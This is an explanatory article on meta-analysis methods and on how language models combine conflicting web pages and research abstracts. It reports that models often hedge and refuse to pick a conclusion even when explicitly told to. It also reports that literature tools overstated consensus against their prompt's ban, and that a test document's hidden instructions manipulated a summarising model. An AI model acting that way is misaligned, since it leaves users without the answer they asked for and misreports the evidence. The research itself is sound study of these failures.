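A vote count comes out two to one for the effect, although two thirds of the people were in the study that found little effect. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a more extreme example, in which two significant studies with 50 people between them outvote a study of 550. Studies A and B in the table have weights of 25 and study C has 100, so the weighted average is (25 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.1)/150 = 0.25. Its standard error is 1/√150 = 0.08, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.41.

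This is the fixed-effect model, and it assumes that all three studies estimate the same true effect. To check the assumption, one adds up the squared distances of the estimates from the average, each multiplied by the study's weight:

Q = 25 × 0.35² + 25 × 0.25² + 100 × 0.15² = 6.9

If the studies differed only by chance, Q would average 2, one less than the number of studies, and would reach 6.9 about 3% of the time. The excess is a sign of heterogeneity, meaning that the true effect differs from study to study. Reviewers often report the excess as I², the share of the variation not due to chance, which here is (6.9 − 2)/6.9 = 71%.

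I² doesn't measure how much the effects differ. If true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, I² is about 20% for studies with a standard error of 0.2 and 80% for studies with a standard error of 0.05. The standard deviation itself, written τ, is the more useful figure. A common formula, which Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986, gives

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (W − (sum of w²)/W)

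where k is the number of studies and W is their total weight. In the example, τ² is 4.875/75 = 0.065, so τ is about 0.25.

The random-effects model adds τ² to each study's squared standard error before calculating the weights. A and B each get a weight of 1/(0.04 + 0.065) = 9.5, and C gets 1/(0.01 + 0.065) = 13.3. The average rises to 0.36, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.71. The interval is wider because three studies are a small sample of the settings in which the effect might vary. If τ is 0.25, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −0.24 and 0.97. McKenzie and Brennan suggest reporting such a prediction interval, because an average can mislead when a treatment helps in some studies and harms in others.

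The fixed-effect model produces too many false alarms when effects vary between studies. Suppose a treatment's effect averages zero across settings but has a standard deviation of 0.2. With 21 studies like those in the first example, the fixed-effect average will be statistically significant 17% of the time instead of 5%. The random-effects model avoids most of these extra false alarms, but it gives small studies a larger share of the weight. If small studies overestimate the effect, as they often do for reasons described below, the random-effects average overestimates it by more than the fixed-effect average does.

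### When the studies answer different questions

Trials can conflict without any of them being wrong, for example, when a drug works only in younger patients. The overall average then depends on which patients the researchers happened to recruit, and running more trials of the same kinds would only estimate that average more precisely.

Reviewers for Cochrane, which publishes the handbook, therefore decide which studies belong together by comparing their patients, treatments, control conditions and outcomes. They can also use meta-regression, which predicts a study's effect from features such as the patients' average age. McKenzie and Brennan warn that this has a high risk of false positives. Studies differ in many ways, so some feature will usually correlate with the results by chance.

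Small differences in method can greatly change a study's results, at least in psychology. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, describe experiments on how people learn categories. The original study found an effect of 1.49, and the first replication found 0.17. Two of Lewis's team then removed a handful of minor differences in procedure, one group at a time, though none had seemed important in theory. The last of their five replications found 0.71.

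### Missing studies and dependent ones

So far, the reader has seen every study, but researchers and journals tend to publish significant results and leave out the rest, which is called publication bias. In the example of 21 studies, only estimates above 0.39 are significant, so the significant ones average 0.52. Even if the treatment did nothing, the estimates showing a significant benefit would average 0.47. A reader who saw only the published studies could hardly tell a real effect from none.

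A literature containing only the significant studies also looks convincing. About seven of the 21 studies would be significant, and their average of 0.52 is nearly seven standard errors from zero, about as far as the average of all 21. This filter distorts the results of larger studies less. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026) found that, in simulations with a true effect of 0.5, significant estimates were on average less than 13% too high when power was at least 80%.

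If a treatment has no effect and publication bias is the only distortion, it would take about 280 studies to produce seven significant benefits. Far fewer studies are needed if teams also report selectively, since a team can measure several outcomes, try several analyses and report the one that gave a significant benefit. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey by Leslie John and colleagues, which estimated that 36% of researchers had stopped collecting data once a result became significant. Critics think such figures are too high.

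Averaging makes a small, consistent bias more misleading because it reduces random error but leaves the bias in place. If selective reporting raises each estimate by half a standard error, the average of 21 studies is too high by 0.5 × √21 = 2.3 of its own standard errors, and a nonexistent effect will usually look significant. In an example from the blog Data Colada, a researcher pools five studies of a nonexistent effect, each with slight selective reporting. The chance that all five are significant is 1 in 451,398, but the chance that their average is significant is 33%. A failed replication of one of the five would hardly change the average.

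Studies can also share data, authors or methods. Suppose the 21 estimates come from seven teams, three from each, and the errors within a team have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of votes, each team's three estimates count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones, so the 21 count as 10.5. The standard error of their average is then 0.062, compared with 0.044 if all 21 were independent. If each team had analysed one dataset three times, the 21 estimates would count as about seven.

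One research group can have a large influence on a literature. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 138 published and unpublished estimates of whether babies prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. A third of the estimates came from a single laboratory, whose results tended to be larger than those of others. Multilevel models can allow for such clusters by letting estimates from the same team share an error. According to *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 review of moral behaviour, these models could not also correct for publication bias. *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, from May 2026, presents a method that does both.

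### Meta-analyses against large replications

Large replications provide an approximate answer key for checking meta-analyses. In these projects, many laboratories repeat one experiment under a shared, preregistered plan and publish the result whatever it is. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson compared such projects with meta-analyses of the same 15 topics in psychology. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect on 12 of the 15 topics, and the meta-analyses' estimates were on average nearly three times as large as the replications'.

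The figures in Bartoš and colleagues' reanalysis imply an average effect of about 0.42 in the meta-analyses and 0.16 in the replications. The ordinary random-effects meta-analysis found a significant effect on all seven topics where the replication did not.

Lewis and colleagues doubt that publication bias, the obvious explanation, is the whole one. They took 13 of the meta-analyses and discarded every significant result in the expected direction, as if each had been published only because it was significant. This correction is harsh, since with a true effect of 0.3 and no publication bias, the remaining studies in the earlier example would average only 0.19. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but eight of the 13 estimates were still larger than those from the corresponding replications.

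Lewis and colleagues suspect that part of the gap is real. In one of the 15 topics, people imagine meeting a member of another social group and then say how willing they would be to talk to one. In the original study, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. Researchers in the published studies chose a group that suited their own country. In the replication, 34 of the 35 sites used Muslims, although the sites were in nine countries where attitudes probably differed. Laboratories that follow the same protocol share its weaknesses, much as advisers who rely on the same figures share the errors in them.

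The harsh correction can't rule out bias, however, because it assumes that among nonsignificant results, larger estimates are no more likely to be published than smaller ones. If researchers prefer to publish results that nearly reached significance, the estimates from the remaining studies are still too high. Still, Lewis and colleagues found that topics with larger effects in the meta-analyses also tended to have larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. A reader could therefore trust the meta-analyses more to rank the effects than to measure them.

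### Correcting for the missing studies

Most corrections use one of two clues. Selection models use the P values. They estimate how much more likely significant studies are to be published than others, then give more weight to the studies less likely to be published. Suppose that researchers publish every significant benefit in the 21-study example but only one in five of the other results. The published estimates would average 0.43. Counting each of the other published results five times brings the average back to 0.30. The weakness is that analysts have to know the ratio or estimate it from the published studies, and publication decisions may depend on more than whether a result crossed a threshold.

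The second clue is the relationship between a study's size and its effect. If bias hides small studies with small effects, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. A funnel plot, which shows each estimate against its standard error, makes this pattern visible. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging approaches for improving health behaviours in developed countries* (2025), for example, positive effects were overrepresented among the imprecise studies. PET-PEESE fits a line to the estimates to predict the effect that a study with a standard error of zero would find. PET fits the line using the standard error and PEESE using its square, and a preliminary test determines which one is used.

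With few studies, PET and PEESE can give absurd estimates. In the three-study example, PET's line falls from 0.55 at a standard error of 0.2 to 0.10 at 0.1, which gives an estimate of −0.35 at a standard error of zero. PEESE gives −0.05. Both methods also treat every difference between small and large studies as bias, although a treatment may work better in a small study because the team delivers it with more care.

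Because these methods often disagree, a reviewer can choose the one that gives the answer they want. Bartoš and colleagues built a method called RoBMA to avoid this choice. It fits 36 models with different assumptions about whether an effect, heterogeneity and publication bias exist, and gives more weight to the models that predict the data better. They tested it and other methods on the 15 topics from Kvarven and colleagues' comparison.

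| Method | Average estimate relative to the replications | Typical error | Effects found where the replication found none | Effects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, uncorrected | 2.6 times | 0.31 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Selection model (three parameters) | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 times | 0.26 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| RoBMA | 1.2 times | 0.16 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 8 |

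PET-PEESE removed most of the average exaggeration, but its errors on single topics remained almost as large as before because they now went in both directions. RoBMA did better on both counts, partly because it found no strong evidence either way on 12 of the 15 topics. The test was also small, and RoBMA's inventors ran it.

Their other example shows how much the result depends on the models' assumptions. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. Under an early version of RoBMA, whose selection models assumed that journals favour significant results in either direction, the data were 98 times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. When Bartoš and colleagues added models in which journals favour only positive results, that ratio fell to 1.9. Under the full version, which also includes PET and PEESE, the data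 were 2.1 times as probable if the effect doesn't exist as if it does.

*Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* applies RoBMA more widely, and its results suggest that the claim in its title is right. Different corrections also give conflicting results outside psychology. Studies of how much learning pupils lost during the pandemic give an uncorrected average of −0.14 standard deviations, and *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) finds that a selection model's estimate is much closer to that average than PEESE's.

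The latest work tries to estimate the severity of publication bias from outside the literature being combined. Li and colleagues used meta-analyses to forecast two large replications with infants. The first tested whether babies prefer the exaggerated speech that adults use with them. The published estimates averaged 0.69, and 67 laboratories later found an effect of 0.35. A selection model that estimated the bias from the published studies wrongly raised the average to 0.92. Li and colleagues instead assumed that significant positive results were 4.7 times as likely to be published as others, a ratio from earlier work on developmental psychology. With this correction, their forecasts for the individual sites were too high by 0.06 on average, down from 0.36. Adding meta-regression on the babies' age, the test language and the method made the forecasts worse.

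In the second replication, which tested the preference for helpful characters, the same correction reduced the average error only from 0.30 to 0.24. The ordinary prediction intervals should have contained 95% of the sites' results, but none contained more than 88%. The 4.7 ratio is based on very few meta-analyses. Li and colleagues made their forecasts after both replications had finished, although the person who ran the models had not seen the sites' estimates.

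## Language models that read conflicting sources

A chatbot that searches the web before answering does a quick, informal research review. It retrieves documents that seem relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When the documents disagree, the model has to detect the conflict, identify what kind it is, weigh the documents, and then either give an answer or explain why the evidence doesn't settle the question.

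### Kinds of disagreement

Web pages often disagree without any of them being wrong. Search results for when Toyota first came out give 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates, because the pages refer to different events in the company's history. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators read the Google results for 458 questions, about nine per question, and sorted the questions into five categories, each of which calls for a different kind of answer.

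| Relation between the pages | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | State the answer plainly |
| Complementary | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the sides neutrally |
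| Outdated pages | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong page |

A vote among web pages would often give the wrong number of countries where same-sex marriage is legal. Whenever another country legalises it, pages with the old total outnumber the first page with the new one.

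The best of five models identified the type of conflict correctly 65% of the time, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers had the expected form 59% to 68% of the time. Telling the models the type of conflict raised this to between 88% and 91%, while making them identify it themselves before answering raised it by nine percentage points on average.

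Conflicting opinions were the hardest to handle. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, responded as expected to only 36% of them. When it failed, it usually gave only one side or leaned heavily towards it. When the pages didn't really conflict, its typical mistake was to hedge. A language model graded all these answers and matched human graders on 89 of 100, so differences of a few points mean little.

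### Conflicts between research abstracts

In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) released a larger test that uses research abstracts instead of web pages. They searched a database of published findings for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, that some papers link positively and others negatively, and retrieved two to four abstracts for each pair. An AI agent sorted the resulting questions into four states of evidence and proposed answers. Two specialists checked a sample of 5,000 questions, of which 3,602 passed their review and a final automatic filter.

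| State of the evidence | Questions | Example | What the abstracts report | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | How is interferon associated with leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells? | Interferon treatment is linked to leukopenia, and adding the drug matrine lowers the risk | Combine the findings |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | How does oxidised LDL cholesterol affect the protein cytochrome c? | More release in artery muscle cells, but a weaker response in another cell type | Answer for the cells that the question names |
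| Substantive conflict | 780 | What is the relationship between the hormone ANP and the enzyme renin? | Some rat studies report stimulation, others inhibition | Choose the better-supported conclusion (here inhibition) and mention the opposing findings |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? | Only how prolactin affects sodium | Point out what is missing |

Eight models first had to name the state of the evidence. In a separate test, they answered each question twice, once from the abstracts alone and once after being told the correct state and the rule for handling it. The table shows the percentage of states each model named correctly and how often the main conclusion of its second answer agreed with the reference answer.

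| Model | Named the state | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Substantive conflict | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59 | 85 | 82 | 12 | 96 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 62 | 89 | 77 | 4 | 99 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50 | 84 | 72 | 7 | 58 |
| MedGemma-27B | 57 | 86 | 81 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62 | 92 | 92 | 10 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 75 | 95 | 93 | 13 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 79 | 96 | 93 | 19 | 100 |
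| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78 | 92 | 93 | 34 | 100 |

The models identified only about half of the substantive conflicts, and in 35% of cases they wrongly attributed the disagreement to differences in study conditions. Telling them the state of the evidence and instructing them to choose one conclusion raised average agreement on these questions only from 12.9% to 13.8%. MedGemma, which is Gemma with further training on medical text, did slightly better than Gemma on conflicts but no better on missing evidence.

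A coin toss between two opposing conclusions would match the reference about half the time. The eight models did much worse because they usually didn't choose a conclusion. In 69% of the 5,376 failures, the answer had no preferred conclusion. In another 15%, the answer gave a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported, and the model had misread the evidence in only 1.5%. When the models did choose, they matched the reference only slightly more often than a coin toss would, with 862 answers that matched and 815 that gave a different but supported conclusion.

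DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposed the reference answers, answered the test questions and graded the results. When Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded a sample of 400 answers, it accepted 24% of those on substantive conflicts instead of 15%, but the gap between these questions and the others remained.

### When it is right not to choose

A refusal to choose is not always a mistake, though the grading rules count it as a failure on a substantive conflict "even if scientifically defensible". Abstracts leave out much of what a reviewer would use to settle a disagreement, such as procedural details, and Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

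Whether to commit also depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining earns nothing. Someone who is right with probability p gains by answering only if

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer about a drug does three times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when its answer is at least 75% likely to be right. The benchmark gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

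Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. One says that the gene variant MTHFR 677TT raises the risk of colorectal cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash relied on a meta-analysis among the abstracts to answer that the variant lowers the risk, and was marked wrong. The program that proposed the reference answers may be part of the problem. It gave a review article a starting weight of 0.62 and a single original study 0.65, with at most 0.02 more for the journal's standing, so a review of dozens of studies started with slightly less weight than one experiment. The specialists checked the proposed answers against the abstracts, but confirming an answer is easier than reaching it independently.

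However, the specialists kept only questions where they thought the evidence clearly favoured one conclusion. In one case, preliminary findings conflicted with a randomised trial, and models often mentioned the trial only among the limitations, so a doctor reading that answer would miss the most important fact. The models were also explicitly told to choose, but did not. The low scores are good evidence that these models hedge by default, but weaker evidence that they would weigh the studies badly if they had the full papers.

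The two benchmarks also reward opposite behaviour. Cattan and colleagues expect a neutral summary of conflicting research on fasting and diabetes, but Zhang and colleagues would fail that answer. An answer that names the better-supported side, explains why and says how sure one can be would serve most readers better than a summary or verdict alone.

### Number, order and quality

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six small open-weight models on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The models were right 82.4% of the time without any page, 91.6% with only the correct page and 42.5% with only the wrong one. With both pages, they were right 82.5% of the time if the correct page came first and 71.4% if it came second. Reading both pages was therefore no better than reading neither,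 and it lowered accuracy when the correct page came second. Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model.

When Han and colleagues put a correct page in front of a wrong one, four of the six models became more certain, even though contradiction should make a reader less sure.

Han and colleagues also tried to make the models abstain when they were likely to be wrong. When the models had only the wrong page, their own confidence didn't help, because the quarter of answers they were most confident in was slightly less accurate than the rest. Adding a program that had learned to spot confidently wrong answers improved accuracy by 33 points over confidence alone when the models answered only a quarter of the questions. However, Han and colleagues trained a separate program for each arrangement of pages, and a real system can't tell in advance that the only page it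 found is the wrong one. A single program trained across arrangements did worse than confidence alone.

Models don't reliably follow the majority of their sources. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, gave a small Google model seven documents per question. Five contained the right answer, one contained a plausible falsehood, and one gave a wrong answer along with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model. The model's summaries were right on 25% of questions in one dataset and 16% in another. Asking it to include only what most documents supported raised these figures to 28% and 30%. The hidden instructions probably caused most of the errors, since an ordinary reader would have had little trouble choosing the answer that five of the seven documents gave.

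Other prompts instruct the model to judge its sources instead of counting how many agree. The one in *ConflictScore* (2026), for example, tells it to consider their quality, recency and credibility and to put accuracy above agreement with the majority. This helps only if the model can recognise a weak study.

### Tests against expert reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. One was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medicine does, and the review found no difference. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each finding and five possible answers, including "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions.

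All 24 models were less sceptical of weak studies than the reviewers. They also did better when more of the individual studies agreed with the review, as one would expect if they were counting conclusions. This doesn't prove that they were counting, because a review that contradicts most of its studies is harder for any reader to match, and a language model, DeepSeek V3, classified which studies agreed.

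Models do better when they read one paper at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models' answers with those of expert panels on the same questionnaire about 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. The answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from the experts', while two Gemini models more readily judged that a paper met the criteria for a cancer-causing microbe. All four models were weakest at judging methods and at finding contradictions within a paper.

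Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested the whole process on a subject whose literature they already knew. In an earlier review, Schultz and others had found 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Only 18 discuss it in any depth.

Five AI tools searched for these articles. Each found between 7 and 42, and together they found 57. The results depended heavily on access. After a researcher logged in to a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The American Meteorological Society's website had blocked Claude Code entirely, though most of the society's articles are free to read. A tool meant to combine the literature may therefore combine only the articles that publishers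 and subscriptions let it reach.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave three tools all 102 articles. Each tool recognised the 18 substantial ones, but also classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Codex classed 84 articles as substantial, 66 of which were passing mentions. If every article it selected had a vote on a question about the plume, most of the votes would come from papers that hadn't studied it.

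Two experts graded the tools' written syntheses without knowing which tool wrote each one, and found them mostly accurate but not insightful. One expert, the lead author of the earlier review, clearly preferred Claude's, while the other rated all three about equally. When asked where the literature agrees, all three tools overstated the agreement, and one wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden calling anything a consensus without evidence. One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist, an error that also appears in several of the articles. The plume was originally defined as warm, dry air above a moist layer.

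### Scoring sources by their agreement

Jiang and colleagues' remedy for manipulated sources, called Truthful Text Summarization, drops unreliable documents before the model writes its summary:

1. Divide the sources at random into two groups, summarise each group and break each summary into single claims.
2. Have a model record whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address every claim from the other group, so that no source influences the claims that test it.
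3. Score each source by how often its stance matches another source's on the same claim, minus how often it matches on different claims.
4. Drop the sources that score below a threshold and write the summary from the rest.

The subtraction in step 3 removes agreement that carries no information. Suppose half the claims are true, and two independent sources each take the right stance 80% of the time. Their stances match on the same claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and on different claims with probability 0.5, so they score 0.18. Two sources that contradict everything always match, whether on the same claim or different ones, so they score 0. When Jiang and colleagues added four such sources to the test, scoring by majority support rewarded these sources, but Jiang and colleagues' method scored them near zero.

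With the method, summaries were right on 72% and 77% of the questions in the two datasets, up from 25% and 16%. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported gave 39% and 38%.

The guarantee behind the score assumes that sources err independently, so it can fail when a few sources are copies. Suppose four independent sources are right about 80% of the claims and three copies of a bad page are right about 30%. A copy scores 0.5 with each of the other copies and −0.12 with each independent source, for an average of 0.087. An independent source scores 0.18 with each of the other three and −0.12 with each copy, for an average of 0.03. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06, so the method would keep the three copies and drop the four good sources. Their experiment couldn't reveal this weakness because its four best documents were paraphrases of one reference answer, so the documents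 that agreed most were also the correct ones. On the open web, the method needs copy detection like that developed for bookstores.

Another approach is to have several models judge each paper. Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, had ten models score 31 papers on three hypotheses about predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its input and passes on the errors. The models' scores were much closer to one another than shuffled scores, with a mean squared difference of 0.11 against 0.67. The scoring was therefore consistent, but models that share mistakes would also be consistent. The papers closest to the overall trend included theoretical works that had helped to develop the hypotheses, so an average over all 31 mixes evidence for the theory with statements of it.

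### Tools that show the share of papers saying yes

Some literature tools display a vote count. The best known, Consensus, searches more than 200 million papers. Clarkson University's *Consensus Tips 1* (2026) describes how its Consensus Meter sorts papers on a yes-or-no question into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no". In an example from SMU Libraries, the question was whether chess training improves children's academic performance. Of 17 studies, the meter put 7 under "yes", 2 under "possibly", 4 under "mixed" and 4 under "no".

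These bars don't show whether chess training works, because the meter has the usual faults of vote counting. It ignores the size and precision of each estimate, so a large trial and a classroom experiment each count as one paper, and it leaves out unpublished studies.

Search ranking also determines which papers count. According to Ohio University Libraries' *Consensus*, the tool analyses only the top results, and UBC Wiki reports that it ranks papers by citation count, recency and journal impact as well as relevance. If striking positive findings attract more citations, the meter is more likely to count them.

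The company behind Consensus says its tool can't cite papers that don't exist but can misread real ones, according to TMC Library. The passing mentions in the Spanish plume test show how such a misreading could become a vote. Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't test Consensus, so its error rate may differ. The meter also works from summaries of the sources, according to Bentley University's *what is consensus ai*, and summaries seldom give enough detail to judge a study's methods.

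Beside the count, Consensus shows how many of the "yes" papers are randomised trials, how often others have cited them and how highly their journals rank. Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, finds the journal ranking the most dubious of these signs of quality. He adds that a language model assigns the label "randomised trial", which doesn't show whether the researchers ran the trial properly. These details help a careful reader, but the percentages still aren't weighted by quality.

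### Several papers, one dataset

Counting papers also goes wrong when researchers publish repeatedly on the same data. Suppose a search finds twelve papers on whether a diet lowers blood pressure, with eight in favour and four against. Six of the eight analyse the same group of 2,000 nurses. Counting each dataset once gives three in favour and four against.

To avoid counting one study more than once, a reviewer can record each paper's authors, the study's name or registration number, where and when it recruited people, and how many took part. Papers that match on these points form one group, which contributes a single estimate, either from its most complete report or from an average. If the papers overlap only partly, the formula for the effective number of votes gives a rough weight, as in the earlier example of teams that each produced three estimates.

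Review articles need the same check, because a meta-analysis already includes the results of the trials it combines. If a model reads the meta-analysis together with two of those trials, it reads results from the same patients twice.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has a similar overlap because some questions share source papers. To estimate the uncertainty of their scores, they sorted the 3,602 questions into 3,487 connected groups, then repeatedly drew random samples of whole groups instead of single questions.

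Language models could do much of the recording. In the Spanish plume test, Codex and Claude filled in a table with a row for every article, and all 201 of their supporting quotations appeared word for word in the articles. A script can check such quotations, and a fixed rule can then group the papers and combine the estimates. The benefit of recording seems to be lost if the model does the grouping and combining itself. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B list the conditions and findings of each abstract before answering, its average agreement with the reference answers was 64.9%, versus 66.4% with the same instructions but no list.
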